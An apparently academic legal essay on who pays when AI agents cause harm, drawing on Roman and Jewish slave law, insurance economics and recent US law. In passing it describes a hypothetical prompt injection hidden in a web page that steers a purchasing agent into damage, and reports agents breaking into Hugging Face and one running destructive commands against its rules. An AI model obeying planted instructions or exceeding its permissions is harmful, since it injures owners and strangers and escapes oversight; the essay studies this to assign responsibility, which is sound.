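Roman law let the owner of an ox or a slave either pay or surrender the wrongdoer, but the jurists saw the two kinds of wrongdoer as very different. An animal lacked reason, in Ulpian's view, whereas a slave might know the law, break it deliberately and hide what he had done. Some of the old rules worked only because the slave had a mind, and those rules are the least likely to suit an AI agent.

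### Who was capable of doing wrong

Ulpian asks whether a madman who damages property owes anything (9.2.5.2 in Scott's translation). The earlier jurist Pegasus had said no, because a person who is out of his mind cannot be careless. Ulpian agrees, and treats the madman like an animal, a small child or a tile that falls from a roof. Labeo held an older boy liable because he would also be liable for theft, and Ulpian accepts this if the boy is capable of doing wrong.

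When the immediate cause of the harm had no such capacity, the jurists looked for a person behind it. Celsus allowed a claim against anyone who gave a madman a sword (9.2.7.6). Proculus thought that a man who provoked a dog into biting someone was liable under the Aquilian law. Julian agreed only if the man had been holding the dog, and otherwise allowed a different claim.

Deibel (2021), in *Back to (for) the Future*, explains that responsibility in Rome depended on mental capacity, not legal personhood. Slaves had that capacity, so a slave was responsible for his wrongs, and his victim could sue him once he was free, even if his former master had known of the wrong and was also liable (9.4.6).

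A slave who hoped for freedom had to think about the lawsuits that might follow it, and the hope was often realistic. Deibel cites an estimate that owners in the early empire freed a tenth of their slaves every five years. At that rate, a slave who lived another 20 years had about a one-in-three chance of being freed. Masters used the prospect of freedom to encourage good work, and a slave could save towards its price in the peculium.

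*The mind of the slave* (Giannella, 2014) describes a slave called Cupitus, whose master's will freed him once he had settled the accounts and the master's son had turned sixteen. The son's guardians gave Cupitus extra work, and he did it. But the boy died before turning sixteen, so on a strict reading Cupitus could never have become free. The jurist Scaevola reported a more humane answer, that Cupitus became free when the boy would have turned sixteen.

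An AI agent resembles the slave in one respect, because it can read a rule and take it into account. The agent is closer to the ox in other respects, because it has no prospect of freedom, no one will ever be able to sue it, and as far as anyone knows it does not mind what happens to it.

### The Sadducees and the burned stack

Jewish law treated the slave's understanding as a reason to excuse the master. The Mishnah presents the rule in a dispute between the Sadducees and the Pharisees, two rival groups of the Second Temple period (translation in the Posen Library's *Pharisees and Sadducees Debate Halakhah*).

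The Sadducees complained that the Pharisees held an owner liable for damage by his ox or donkey but not for damage by his slave. They argued that he had even more reason to pay for damage by his slave, because he had a duty to make his slave keep the religious commandments and no such duty for his animals.

The Pharisees replied that a slave, unlike an ox, has understanding. They argued that if masters were liable for their slaves, a slave angry at his master could burn another person's stack of grain as often as he liked, and the master would have to pay each time. The Mishnah's account ends with this reply, and the rabbis who compiled it sided with the Pharisees, so the Sadducees may have had an answer that nobody recorded.

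Roman law offers one possible answer to the Pharisees' argument. A master could limit his loss by surrendering the slave to the man whose grain the slave had burned. The prospect of belonging to that man gave the slave a strong reason not to burn the grain. The argument is therefore much weaker against capped liability than against unlimited liability for a slave's acts.

An AI agent is unlikely to damage a stranger's property out of anger at its owner, but an outsider might use the agent to harm the owner in this way. Suppose a competitor of the firm in the invented case hides a prompt injection in a web page and makes the purchasing agent do 200,000 euros of damage to the stranger. If the firm is fully liable whatever the cause, the competitor has cost it 200,000 euros for the price of a web page. This is possible because the agent, unlike an ox, can understand written instructions.

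In this case the malice is the competitor's, whereas the slave in the Mishnah's case acted on his own anger. Roman law had a closer equivalent, which let an owner sue an outsider who corrupted his slave for making the slave worse. Giannella argues that the jurists who discussed this claim played down the slave's capacity to choose and stressed the force that the corrupter had to use. Their account is doubtful for a human being but fits an agent that obeys hidden instructions fairly well. The firm could use a similar claim to recover its loss from the competitor.

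The Pharisees went further and excused the master altogether. For AI agents this would be a mistake, because the competitor may be impossible to find and the stranger would then bear the whole loss. The firm chose what the agent could read and how it could act on it, whereas the stranger controlled neither. The Pharisees' argument is more persuasive when the claimant manipulated the agent, because someone who tricks it into damaging his own property should not be able to collect from the firm.

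### Celsus on the slave who obeyed

The slave in the Mishnah acted against his master, but a slave might also do wrong on his master's orders. Ulpian discusses at 9.4.2 whether such a slave is guilty. Celsus thought the answer depended on which law applied. Under the Twelve Tables, a theft that the master knew about still counted as the slave's wrong, and Celsus took the reason to be that slaves should not obey their masters in such matters. The later Aquilian law made the master directly liable and excused the slave who obeyed, because he would have been put to death for refusing.

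Ulpian writes that the excuse might work for a slave acting on orders, but he finds it hard to see how it helps one whose master merely failed to stop him. He preferred Julian's view that victims could bring a noxal action over the slave under the newer laws as well. On this view, making the master liable adds to his burden without excusing the slave.

The dispute affected who paid if the slave was later sold or freed. Suppose a master orders his slave to smash a merchant's jars, then sells him. If Celsus was right, the slave did nothing wrong, so the merchant can sue only the former master. On Julian's view, the merchant can instead sue the buyer, who must pay or give up the slave. If the master had freed the slave instead of selling him, Julian's view would make the slave himself liable for carrying out an order he could have refused only at the risk of his life.

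### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) revive the principle that Celsus found in the Twelve Tables. They propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law, and should refuse illegal orders. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which break the law for their principals whenever they expect to get away with it.

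Their strongest case is government, where legal immunity often protects officials from lawsuits. In one scenario, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill a political opponent, and the agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human soldiers would have had a duty to disobey. The president might be immune from prosecution, so the threat of liability might not have prevented the order.

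Celsus's excuse does not apply to an AI agent, because no one can threaten it with death as a Roman master could threaten a slave. Requiring the agent to refuse is therefore not cruel, but without that fear, punishing it for obeying would not do much good either. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on design. They agree that the stabber, not the knife, is to blame for a stabbing, but they think that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

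O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken its own duties and make the deployer pay, which could help extend vicarious liability to AI agents. Like Julian, they insist that the subordinate's duty does not excuse anyone above it.

Many legal duties depend on what someone knew or intended. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could treat an agent as knowing any information it received while doing the task, and could infer its intention from its instructions and written reasoning. They admit that this reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision. Roman judges could not directly observe a slave's mind either, but they could assume that he wanted to avoid pain and gain his freedom.

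A law-following purchasing agent would help the supplier if the firm told it to order 30,000 euros' worth of goods that the firm never intended to pay for. The agent should refuse to take part in the fraud, and the supplier would lose nothing. Such an agent would help less in a case like PocketOS, where nobody gave an unlawful order and the agent broke the rules it already had.

Developers have not yet shown that they can reliably build law-following agents. In February 2025, OpenAI's published guidelines required its models to comply with applicable laws. Seventeen months later, its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards. It is also unclear which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it may take. More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following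 AI* (2026) does not attempt to state a consensus.

### The objection to borrowing from slave law

Roman slave law treated human beings as property, and some lawyers think this makes it a poor authority for any new rule. Chesterman writes that "long discarded laws associated with slavery" are not the strongest support for a digital peculium, and cites a 2019 book by Mark Chinen. He also thinks comparing AI systems with oppressed people is dangerous, because it can trivialise what those people achieved in winning their rights.

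O'Keefe and colleagues face the same difficulty, because enslaved people are the main historical example of beings with legal duties and no rights. They say they mention the example only for completeness, and quote Roger Michalski's remark that American slavery codes "should not serve as a model for, really, anything". Hernandez Delgado's *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) points to a less troubling comparison in Spanish law, which recognises certain "entities without legal personality".

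Heine and Quintavalla reply that they borrow only the structure of the problem. A firm cannot supervise every decision its agent makes, just as a master could not supervise every decision of his slave, so in both cases the law has to divide the risk of bad decisions between the owner and outsiders. They concede that the slave's humanity may matter for the details of the incentives. Deibel also calls slavery immoral and does not propose reviving Roman remedies. She studies them because she thinks modern law still depends on the Roman division between persons and things.

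The objection is right that Roman rules are a poor authority here. As Chesterman notes, nothing prevents a legislature from creating a fund for AI agents today, so the proposal has to succeed on its merits whether or not the Romans had something similar. But the old rules can still be useful evidence of how people divided a loss.

The calculations for noxal surrender need correcting because they count only what the owner and the victim lost. A slave who passed to his victim's household might lose his home and face revenge, and the jurists did not count this against the rule's benefits. The slave therefore bore part of the risk that Roman law seemed to divide between the owner and the victim.

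### Which rules survive without the slave's motives

Heine and Quintavalla's reply holds only for rules that would still work if the wrongdoer wanted nothing for itself. The table applies this test to the main rules on slaves.

| Rule | What the slave's motives contributed | What is left for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The master owes the full price of deals he ordered | Nothing | The whole rule |
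| The master owes full damages for a wrong he knew of and could have stopped | Nothing | The whole rule |
| Contract creditors can claim only up to the value of the fund | Care for money that might buy freedom | The limit on the claim |
| The master can surrender the wrongdoer instead of paying | Fear of the victim's revenge | The limit on the master's loss |
| A freed slave is liable for his earlier wrongs | Fear of a later lawsuit | Nothing |
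| Jewish law excuses the master | The danger that a slave would act from spite | A concern about manipulation by outsiders |

The first two rules carry over to autonomous agents unchanged because they depend only on what the master did or knew. The two caps can still be calculated, but they lose the slave's own caution, which helped make them tolerable to creditors and victims. A slave who had saved 900 of the 1,000 sesterces he needed for his freedom had good reason not to risk them on a doubtful cargo, so his creditors could rely on his caution as well as his money.

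A supplier who deals with the purchasing agent can rely only on the money in the fund. Suppose the agent's indifference to the fund raises the chance of non-payment from 2 to 5 per cent. On a bill of 30,000 euros backed by a fund of 10,000, the supplier would have to add about 1,053 euros to the price to break even, up from 408 at the lower risk. A digital peculium would therefore need spending limits or supervision to replace the slave's caution, or a larger fund than a Roman creditor would have required.

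In other ways, creditors are better off because an AI agent lacks a slave's motives. Slaves had reasons to steal, run away or take bribes, and Giannella finds that Roman writers worried constantly about betrayal by the talented slaves they depended on. An AI agent has no obvious use for stolen money. It may still pursue its task in ways its owner would never accept, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Arbel and colleagues hope the threat of losing its funds would deter an agent, but that threat would not make it care about the creditors once its task was finished.

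### If some AI systems had interests

Chesterman sees no evidence that any current system is conscious, and would keep treating AI as property for now. He accepts that if a machine showed lasting consciousness, empathy and accountability, the law might have to recognise it as a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* makes a case for treating some advanced future systems as persons by nature, like human beings, rather than as persons the law invents, like companies. Under international law, that status would bring basic rights, including freedom from slavery.

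If a system had interests of this kind, handing it to a victim or selling it to pay a debt would raise the same moral objection as Roman surrender. A fund that its owner could empty at will would resemble the peculium at its worst. An owner could still be liable for what he ordered, as an employer is today. It would also become possible to free the system and then sue it, if it were allowed to own property.

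O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could have interests that the law should protect. They also doubt that lawmakers could deny rights forever to agents that had become important to the economy, whatever the moral arguments. An agent with interests might resent its owner too, and an owner with unlimited liability would then face the risk the Pharisees described.

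## How a cap changes the owner's care

A Roman slave who feared revenge or hoped for freedom had his own reasons to be careful. With an AI agent, the people who build and run it have to take the care, by testing it, watching it and restricting what it may do. These precautions cost money, and a cap on liability reduces the damages the owner can avoid by taking them.

### The care calculation

Suppose the firm in the invented case could have its purchasing agent monitored for 3,000 euros a year. Without monitoring, the agent has a 5 per cent chance each year of doing 200,000 euros of damage to a stranger. Monitoring cuts the chance to 2 per cent. The expected damage falls from 10,000 euros a year to 4,000, so spending 3,000 euros prevents an expected 6,000 euros of damage.

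A firm that owes the full damage will pay 3,000 euros for monitoring because this reduces its expected liability by 6,000 euros. Under a cap of 10,000 euros, monitoring saves the firm only 3 per cent of that amount, or 300 euros. If the firm can surrender an agent worth 5,000 euros instead of paying, the saving falls to 150 euros. The firm will not pay for monitoring in either case.

Let H be the harm, C the most the owner can lose, and k the cost of a precaution that lowers the yearly chance of harm from p to q. The precaution is worth taking if k is less than (p − q)H, but the owner gains from it only if k is less than (p − q)C. Monitoring that costs 3,000 euros a year and lowers the yearly chance of harm by 0.03 would benefit the owner only if C were above 100,000 euros.

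| Most the firm can lose (euros) | What monitoring saves it each year (euros) | Does it pay 3,000 for monitoring? |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (the agent) | 150 | No |
| 10,000 (the fund) | 300 | No |
| 50,000 (everything the firm owns) | 1,500 | No |
| 100,000 | 3,000 | It breaks even |
| 200,000 (the full damage) | 6,000 | Yes |

An owner whose liability is capped still takes cheap precautions. If a confirmation step on large orders cost 200 euros a year and reduced the risk as much as monitoring does, the firm would adopt it under the 10,000-euro cap. Owners also have reasons besides liability to take care. An agent can harm its own owner, as when PocketOS lost its data, and a firm whose agent mistreats suppliers will soon have trouble buying stock. But these reasons give a firm little incentive to protect a stranger, who is not a customer and whose loss the firm does not share.

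### Owners who cannot pay

The firm in the third row of the table has unlimited liability, but it still skips the monitoring because it is worth 50,000 euros and cannot lose more than that. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences. In its example, someone with assets of $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000.

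Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, models owners who choose how much care to take and victims who cannot protect themselves. Under strict liability, the owner's total cost is x + p(x)·min(y, h), where x is spending on care, p(x) the chance of harm given that care, y the owner's assets and h the harm. The factor min(y, h) has the same form as the Roman owner's loss under noxal surrender, min(D, V), with the owner's assets in place of the slave's value. In the model, owners with very few assets take no care, and above that level care rises with wealth.

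A negligence rule reduces the problem, because an owner who takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would treat monitoring as proper care, the firm weighs the 3,000-euro cost against its entire expected liability, 5 per cent of C, and not just the reduction from monitoring. Monitoring is then worthwhile once C reaches 60,000 euros instead of 100,000. The firm with 50,000 euros would still not monitor.

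Low assets can also lead people to do more of a risky activity. Shavell imagines an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, because its expected penalty is so small. Likewise, a firm with a 10,000-euro cap would run the unmonitored purchasing agent for any profit above 500 euros a year. A negligence rule doesn't correct this and can make it worse, because a careful owner pays nothing for the accidents that still happen.

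Such owners also will not choose to insure. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that the victim would otherwise bear. Shavell finds that owners who do not mind risk buy no coverage, and that those who do mind it buy none if their assets are low enough.

### Why strangers are the hard case

Company law already caps shareholders' liability. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1991) argue that this cap should not apply to tort victims. They would keep it for contracts, where voluntary creditors can protect themselves. When the creditor is a tort victim, the cap lets the owners alone decide how much of their property the victim can reach.

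Under one proposal, shareholders would pay any damages that exceed the company's assets, in proportion to their holdings. If a company with $2 billion in net assets does $3 billion of damage, a shareholder with 1 per cent of the shares would lose the shares and owe another $10 million. The test for separating tort victims from contractual creditors would be whether the person harmed could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal with the company.

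Some evidence suggests that companies exploit the present rule. Hansmann and Kraakman cite Ringleb and Wiggins, who found that small firms multiplied unusually fast in hazardous American industries between 1967 and 1980 and attributed this largely to a wish to avoid liability. Unlimited liability would lead to other forms of evasion, such as selling a dangerous business to someone with few assets, and Hansmann and Kraakman concede that comparing the two rules depends on facts that are hard to establish. They claim only that defenders of limited liability should now have to justify it. Their proposal seems at least workable, since California's shareholders bore unlimited proportional liability from 1849 to 1931 without obvious damage to the state's industry.

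Limited liability already caps what accident victims can recover at the company's own assets, and that cap is hardest to defend when it applies to them. A digital peculium that covers accidents would add a second, lower cap.

### The case for a cap

The most practical argument for a cap is that insurers need to know the most they could lose. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that capping the liability of AI developers would help make the risk insurable. A known maximum lets an insurer set aside enough money and lets an owner buy cover for everything it might owe. But an insurer can limit its exposure in the policy without a legal cap. Hansmann and Kraakman found that in 1990 most large American companies bought less than $200 million of liability cover, although they could owe more. The companies remained liable for the uninsured part, so they still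 had a reason to be careful.

Many deployers also have little control over their agents. A firm that rents a model cannot retrain it, so liability for a flaw it could neither find nor fix only adds to its costs. This is a fair objection to making deployers pay for everything, but it does not mean the victim should bear the loss, since the victim has even less control and a developer may be able to fix the flaw. The deployer also decides whether to run the agent at all, which accounts it can use and what it can delete, and is solely responsible for any stray access tokens.

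The argument from lost benefits is stronger than it may look, because an owner under full liability pays for all the harm an agent does but may receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the purchasing agent earns the firm 6,000 euros a year and saves its customers another 3,000. With monitoring, care and expected damage cost 7,000 a year, so society gains 2,000. A fully liable firm would still switch the agent off, because it would pay the full 7,000 and receive only 6,000.

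With a 10,000-euro cap, the firm keeps the agent running but stops paying for monitoring. The yearly cost rises to 10,000 euros, exceeding the benefits of 9,000, so the cap has made a useful agent harmful. A public subsidy of 1,500 euros, combined with full liability, would keep both the agent and the monitoring in place. When a technology has benefits that its owners cannot collect, a subsidy is better than a cap on liability.

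Finally, bankruptcy already caps every owner's liability. Trout uses this fact to defend a cap set well above what the liable company could pay from its own assets, with compulsory insurance to cover the amount. Such a cap makes owners answer for more than they do now, but the argument doesn't support low caps. For the firm with 50,000 euros, a limit of 150,000 backed by insurance would be an improvement, whereas a limit of 10,000 would remove four fifths of the incentive that bankruptcy had left.

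### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could bar anyone with too few assets from running an agent. If the minimum were a little over 100,000 euros and there were no cap, every firm that qualified would pay for monitoring. But the rule would also exclude some owners whose agents are worth having. The firm with 50,000 euros, for example, could not run an agent that brings in 20,000 a year, even though that agent is worth running without monitoring. Shavell concludes that the best minimum is always below the full harm, because owners with assets close to that level already have nearly the right incentives, and excluding them would lose more than it gained.

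Compulsory insurance avoids some of this because the owner pays a yearly premium instead of the whole sum. In Shavell's 2005 example, a person with $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of harm, and so faces an expected liability of $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, the fair premium is $5,000. The person then pays for much more of the risk, and will give up the activity if it is worth less than $5,000 to them.

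Whether insurance also improves care depends on whether the insurer can check that the firm monitors its purchasing agent. A fair premium for full cover is 10,000 euros a year without monitoring and 4,000 with it. If the insurer can check, the firm saves 6,000 euros by spending 3,000 on monitoring, exactly as it would under full liability. Otherwise the insurer charges 10,000 either way, so the firm does not monitor. A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, would have to reach 100,000 euros to restore the incentive, which is twice what the firm owns.

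Compulsory insurance is therefore risky for owners who already had enough at stake to be careful, but much less so for owners with a low cap or few assets. These owners were taking little care anyway, and insurance at least guarantees that the victim gets paid.

AI agents may be easier to inspect than most insured risks, since they leave logs and their permissions are written down. But Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that regulators can set the amount of cover well, because no single figure suits firms of different sizes and technologies, and the right figure changes as technology does. The New York taxi companies that carried only the legal minimum are an example of cover set too low. Hansmann and Kraakman do think legal minimums work as a supplement to wider liability. In the 1970s, many small firms with hardly any capital handled hazardous waste in the United States. Congress required minimum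 assets or insurance in 1976, and a 1980 statute let courts hold parent companies, lenders and customers liable. Fewer, larger and better funded firms replaced the small ones.

### What insurers are doing about AI

In 2026 many insurers moved instead to exclude AI risk. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described an industry that was preparing these exclusions as of August. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most policyholders had not checked whether they were still covered.

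Other policies do not mention AI at all. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that the market has no clear standard and that silent wording could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims. Exclusions may not settle such disputes. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new exclusions and points out that AI now drafts marketing material and screens job applicants. If AI has touched nearly everything a business does, a broad exclusion could remove cover for ordinary claims. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

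Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP wants to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Hinton (2026) interviewed her for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* and also says that standard cybersecurity controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. If that figure is right, an insurer that checks only for those controls learns little about how carefully a firm runs its agents.

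Harbor, a San Francisco startup, is trying to observe that care directly. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor raised $10 million in October to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. Shavell's model predicts that insurance improves care under this arrangement. But $10 million is very little next to the risks that larger insurers are giving up, and if a law required cover today, many firms might be unable to buy it.

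### Passing liability up to the developer

Shavell's other remedy is to extend liability to someone who has assets and some control over the risk. For AI agents that is usually the developer. If 1,000 firms run the same purchasing agent, monitoring all of them costs 3 million euros a year, but the developer might be able to correct the underlying fault once for much less. Owing 200,000 euros for each accident gives the developer a reason to make that correction, which a deployer with only 50,000 euros in assets has no reason to demand.

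Trout's 2024 proposal makes developers strictly and exclusively liable for what he calls "Critical AI Occurrences", so victims could not sue anyone else. This reduces litigation and keeps several companies from insuring against the same accident. But it removes the deployer's reason to be careful with permissions, and a developer cannot keep another company's access tokens out of the agent's reach. Exclusive liability therefore suits accidents caused by the model much better than accidents caused by how someone set it up.

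### A pool for the whole industry

American nuclear law combines exclusive liability with a very high cap. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electricity companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The operator of a plant is liable for all nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release it must give up most of its legal defences. In return, its liability stops at the amount of insurance the industry can provide.

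That insurance has two layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025), each site carries $500 million of private cover, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year. If an accident costs more than $500 million, each of the 95 members of a shared pool contributes up to about $158 million. The members are the 94 operating reactors and one former plant in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) still listed 94 licensed reactors in August.

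Together the layers come to $15.5 billion, and a 5 per cent surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion. No reactor has to contribute more than $24.7 million a year, so a full contribution would take over six years and victims might wait for some of the money. Congress decides whether to pay more beyond the cap. The Act now runs until the end of 2065.

No accident has led to claims large enough to reach the second layer. The largest set of claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. They eventually paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the main objection to the cap, which is that it subsidizes the industry by sparing it the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved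 three reactors, has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

This is far better for victims than a fund attached to one plant, but it affects care less than the total suggests, because all reactors contribute equally. The owner of a single reactor pays at most about $166 million after a major accident, whether at that reactor or another. In the care calculation, C is therefore closer to $166 million than to $16.3 billion, although the owner would also lose a valuable plant. The pool gives operators a reason to watch one another, but much of the pressure for safety has to come from the regulator that licenses them.

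*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear energy as the closest parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines, though it acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. Instruments can measure a radioactive release, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that insurers and victims may disagree about what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. There are also far fewer leading AI developers than reactors to share the cost, and a fault in one widely used model could cause accidents at thousands of firms in the same week.

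Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. He expects this to work best for catastrophes that hurt people who are not customers, because market pressure on companies is weakest there. His preferred law, meant to improve care as well as compensation, would make a few major developers insure against catastrophic risks only, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not use an insurer it owned alone, because the risk would never leave the company.

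### Harm that no fund could cover

If an AI system did $1 trillion of damage, a pool the size of the nuclear liability pool would cover 1.6 per cent of it. If the damage included the end of organised society, there would be no court to order payment. Raising the cap does not solve this, because the developer would run out of money long before it had paid for all the harm.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way around the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have been a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the catastrophic risk while they still exist and have the money.

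Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 10 per cent chance of an accident each year. Nearly all such accidents do $1 million of damage, but one in 10,000 does $1 trillion. A safety measure costing $2 million a year would halve both risks. Under ordinary liability, it would save the developer about $50,000 a year on the small accidents and about $50,000 more on the catastrophe, in which the developer can lose only its $10 billion. The developer does not buy the measure because these savings are far below its cost.

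The expected catastrophic loss associated with each small accident is $1 trillion divided by 10,000, or $100 million. If a court adds that sum to the $1 million of compensation, halving the risk saves the developer about $5 million a year, well above what the measure costs.

The result in this example depends on the figure of one in 10,000, which no court could establish with much confidence. If the true figure were one in a million, the right addition would be $1 million. American constitutional law is another obstacle, since the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The method also fails if the worst accidents come without smaller ones first, or if the precautions that prevent small accidents do nothing to prevent large ones.

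Courts could still apply Weil's principle where a smaller incident gives warning of a larger one. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage, and ordinary compensation would cover only the clean-up. An award on Weil's principle would also reflect the harm that similar agents might have done to a hospital or a power grid. A digital peculium that capped all claims would prevent this, because a $100 million award against a fund of 10,000 euros would pay only 10,000 euros.

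## Rules that put no cap on the owner or maker

Most of the law that already applies to AI agents puts no cap on liability. If the firm with the purchasing agent is liable to someone, it owes the whole loss, even if paying it takes everything the firm has. Its main protection is what the claimant must prove to establish that liability.

The supplier has little to prove, because the firm put the agent to work buying stock and so owes the 30,000 euros under the contract. A Roman master similarly owed the debts his appointed manager ran up in the job. The stranger, who lost 200,000 euros, has no contract with anyone and must base a claim on tort law.

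### The agent as an employee

Lior saw little use in comparing AI with animals and argues in the same 2020 article that an employer's vicarious liability for its employees is the better model. The agent works under the firm's direction and for its profit, and it would be odd for the firm to owe less after replacing a human buyer with software.

Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to an AI agent's owner or maker because it requires a wrong by someone else, and the agent has no legal duties to break. O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing such duties on agents, which would remove this obstacle, but no legislature has adopted the proposal.

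Lior avoids the problem by making whoever controls the agent strictly liable, which gives the stranger more than the victim of a human employee would get. Suppose a firm's human buyer reasonably relies on a convincingly forged safety certificate and orders a chemical that later ruins the stranger's warehouse. The firm would owe nothing because nobody there was careless, but it would owe 200,000 euros under Lior's rule if an agent had placed the same order.

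Employment law is more helpful when a company objects that its agent broke the rules. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and caused an accident. His employer had to pay even though it had given him written instructions not to obstruct other buses, because he was doing the job it had hired him to do, however badly. By the same reasoning, if a rental firm had an otherwise good claim against PocketOS, PocketOS could not have relied on its written rules against destructive commands as a defense.

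A court can also skip the comparison with employees and treat what the AI produces as the company's own act. A German court did this when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries, a ruling that the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote about soon afterward, in June 2026. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves, but the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". This approach works best for statements that a company publishes under its own name. It is harder to apply when an AI agent breaks into a network and nobody at the company knew about it.

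### Negligence without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin proposed in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts judge an AI agent's conduct by objective standards. AI programs have no intentions in the sense the law uses, so a rule that depends on intention would let companies avoid liability by handing work to software. Under an objective standard, a court could compare what the program did with what a reasonable person would have done, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable results. The people and companies behind the program would remain responsible, and using an AI agent in place of a human one would not lower their duty of care.

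Judging a purchasing agent against a competent human buyer would supply the wrongful act that the employment analogy lacks. A court would ask what the human would have done in the agent's place, and the firm would pay if the agent did worse. This standard fits poorly where people and software fail in different ways. An agent might read 10,000 contracts without missing a clause and then obey a hidden instruction that no human buyer would have noticed, let alone followed. The human standard would treat obeying the instruction as careless but excuse the agent for missing anything a tired buyer would miss. If the agent were instead compared with a typical AI agent, the firm could defend obeying the instruction as a normal failing of the technology.

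Under ordinary negligence law, liability depends instead on people's conduct. American judges often start from the test that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under this test, it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Monitoring the purchasing agent costs 3,000 euros a year and prevents an expected 6,000 euros of damage, so a firm that doesn't monitor it is negligent.

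The stranger must also prove causation, usually by showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the damage. Monitoring cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, so it would prevent 60 per cent of the accidents that happen without it, which is enough for the stranger to win. If monitoring cut the chance only to 3 per cent, it would still be worth its price, because it would prevent 4,000 euros of expected damage. But it would prevent only 40 per cent of the accidents, so a stranger with no other evidence would always lose. The stranger might be able to prove from the agent's logs that monitoring would have caught this particular error, but the firm holds the logs.

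Even with monitoring, strangers bear an expected 4,000 euros of damage a year. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

Other scholars think critics exaggerate the trouble AI causes for ordinary tort law. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, disputes the claim that an AI system's unpredictability defeats causation. *United Novelty*, the burning rat case, supports him, since the defendant only had to foresee the kind of harm, not the odd way it came about. His argument removes one obstacle for the stranger but does not help against a defendant who took every reasonable precaution.

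### What California's AB 316 changed

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, found no defendant who had won with this argument. It cites Air Canada, which tried the argument after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the discount later. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

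Under AB 316, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their claims, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted. The law does not make anyone strictly liable or shift the burden of proof. The enacted text expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology industry group, had worried that judges might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved.

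If the stranger sued in California, AB 316 would bar both the firm and the developer from arguing that the agent had acted alone. The firm could still argue that it had monitored the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen this kind of damage, or that the developer was to blame. The developer could reply that the firm had given the agent too much access.

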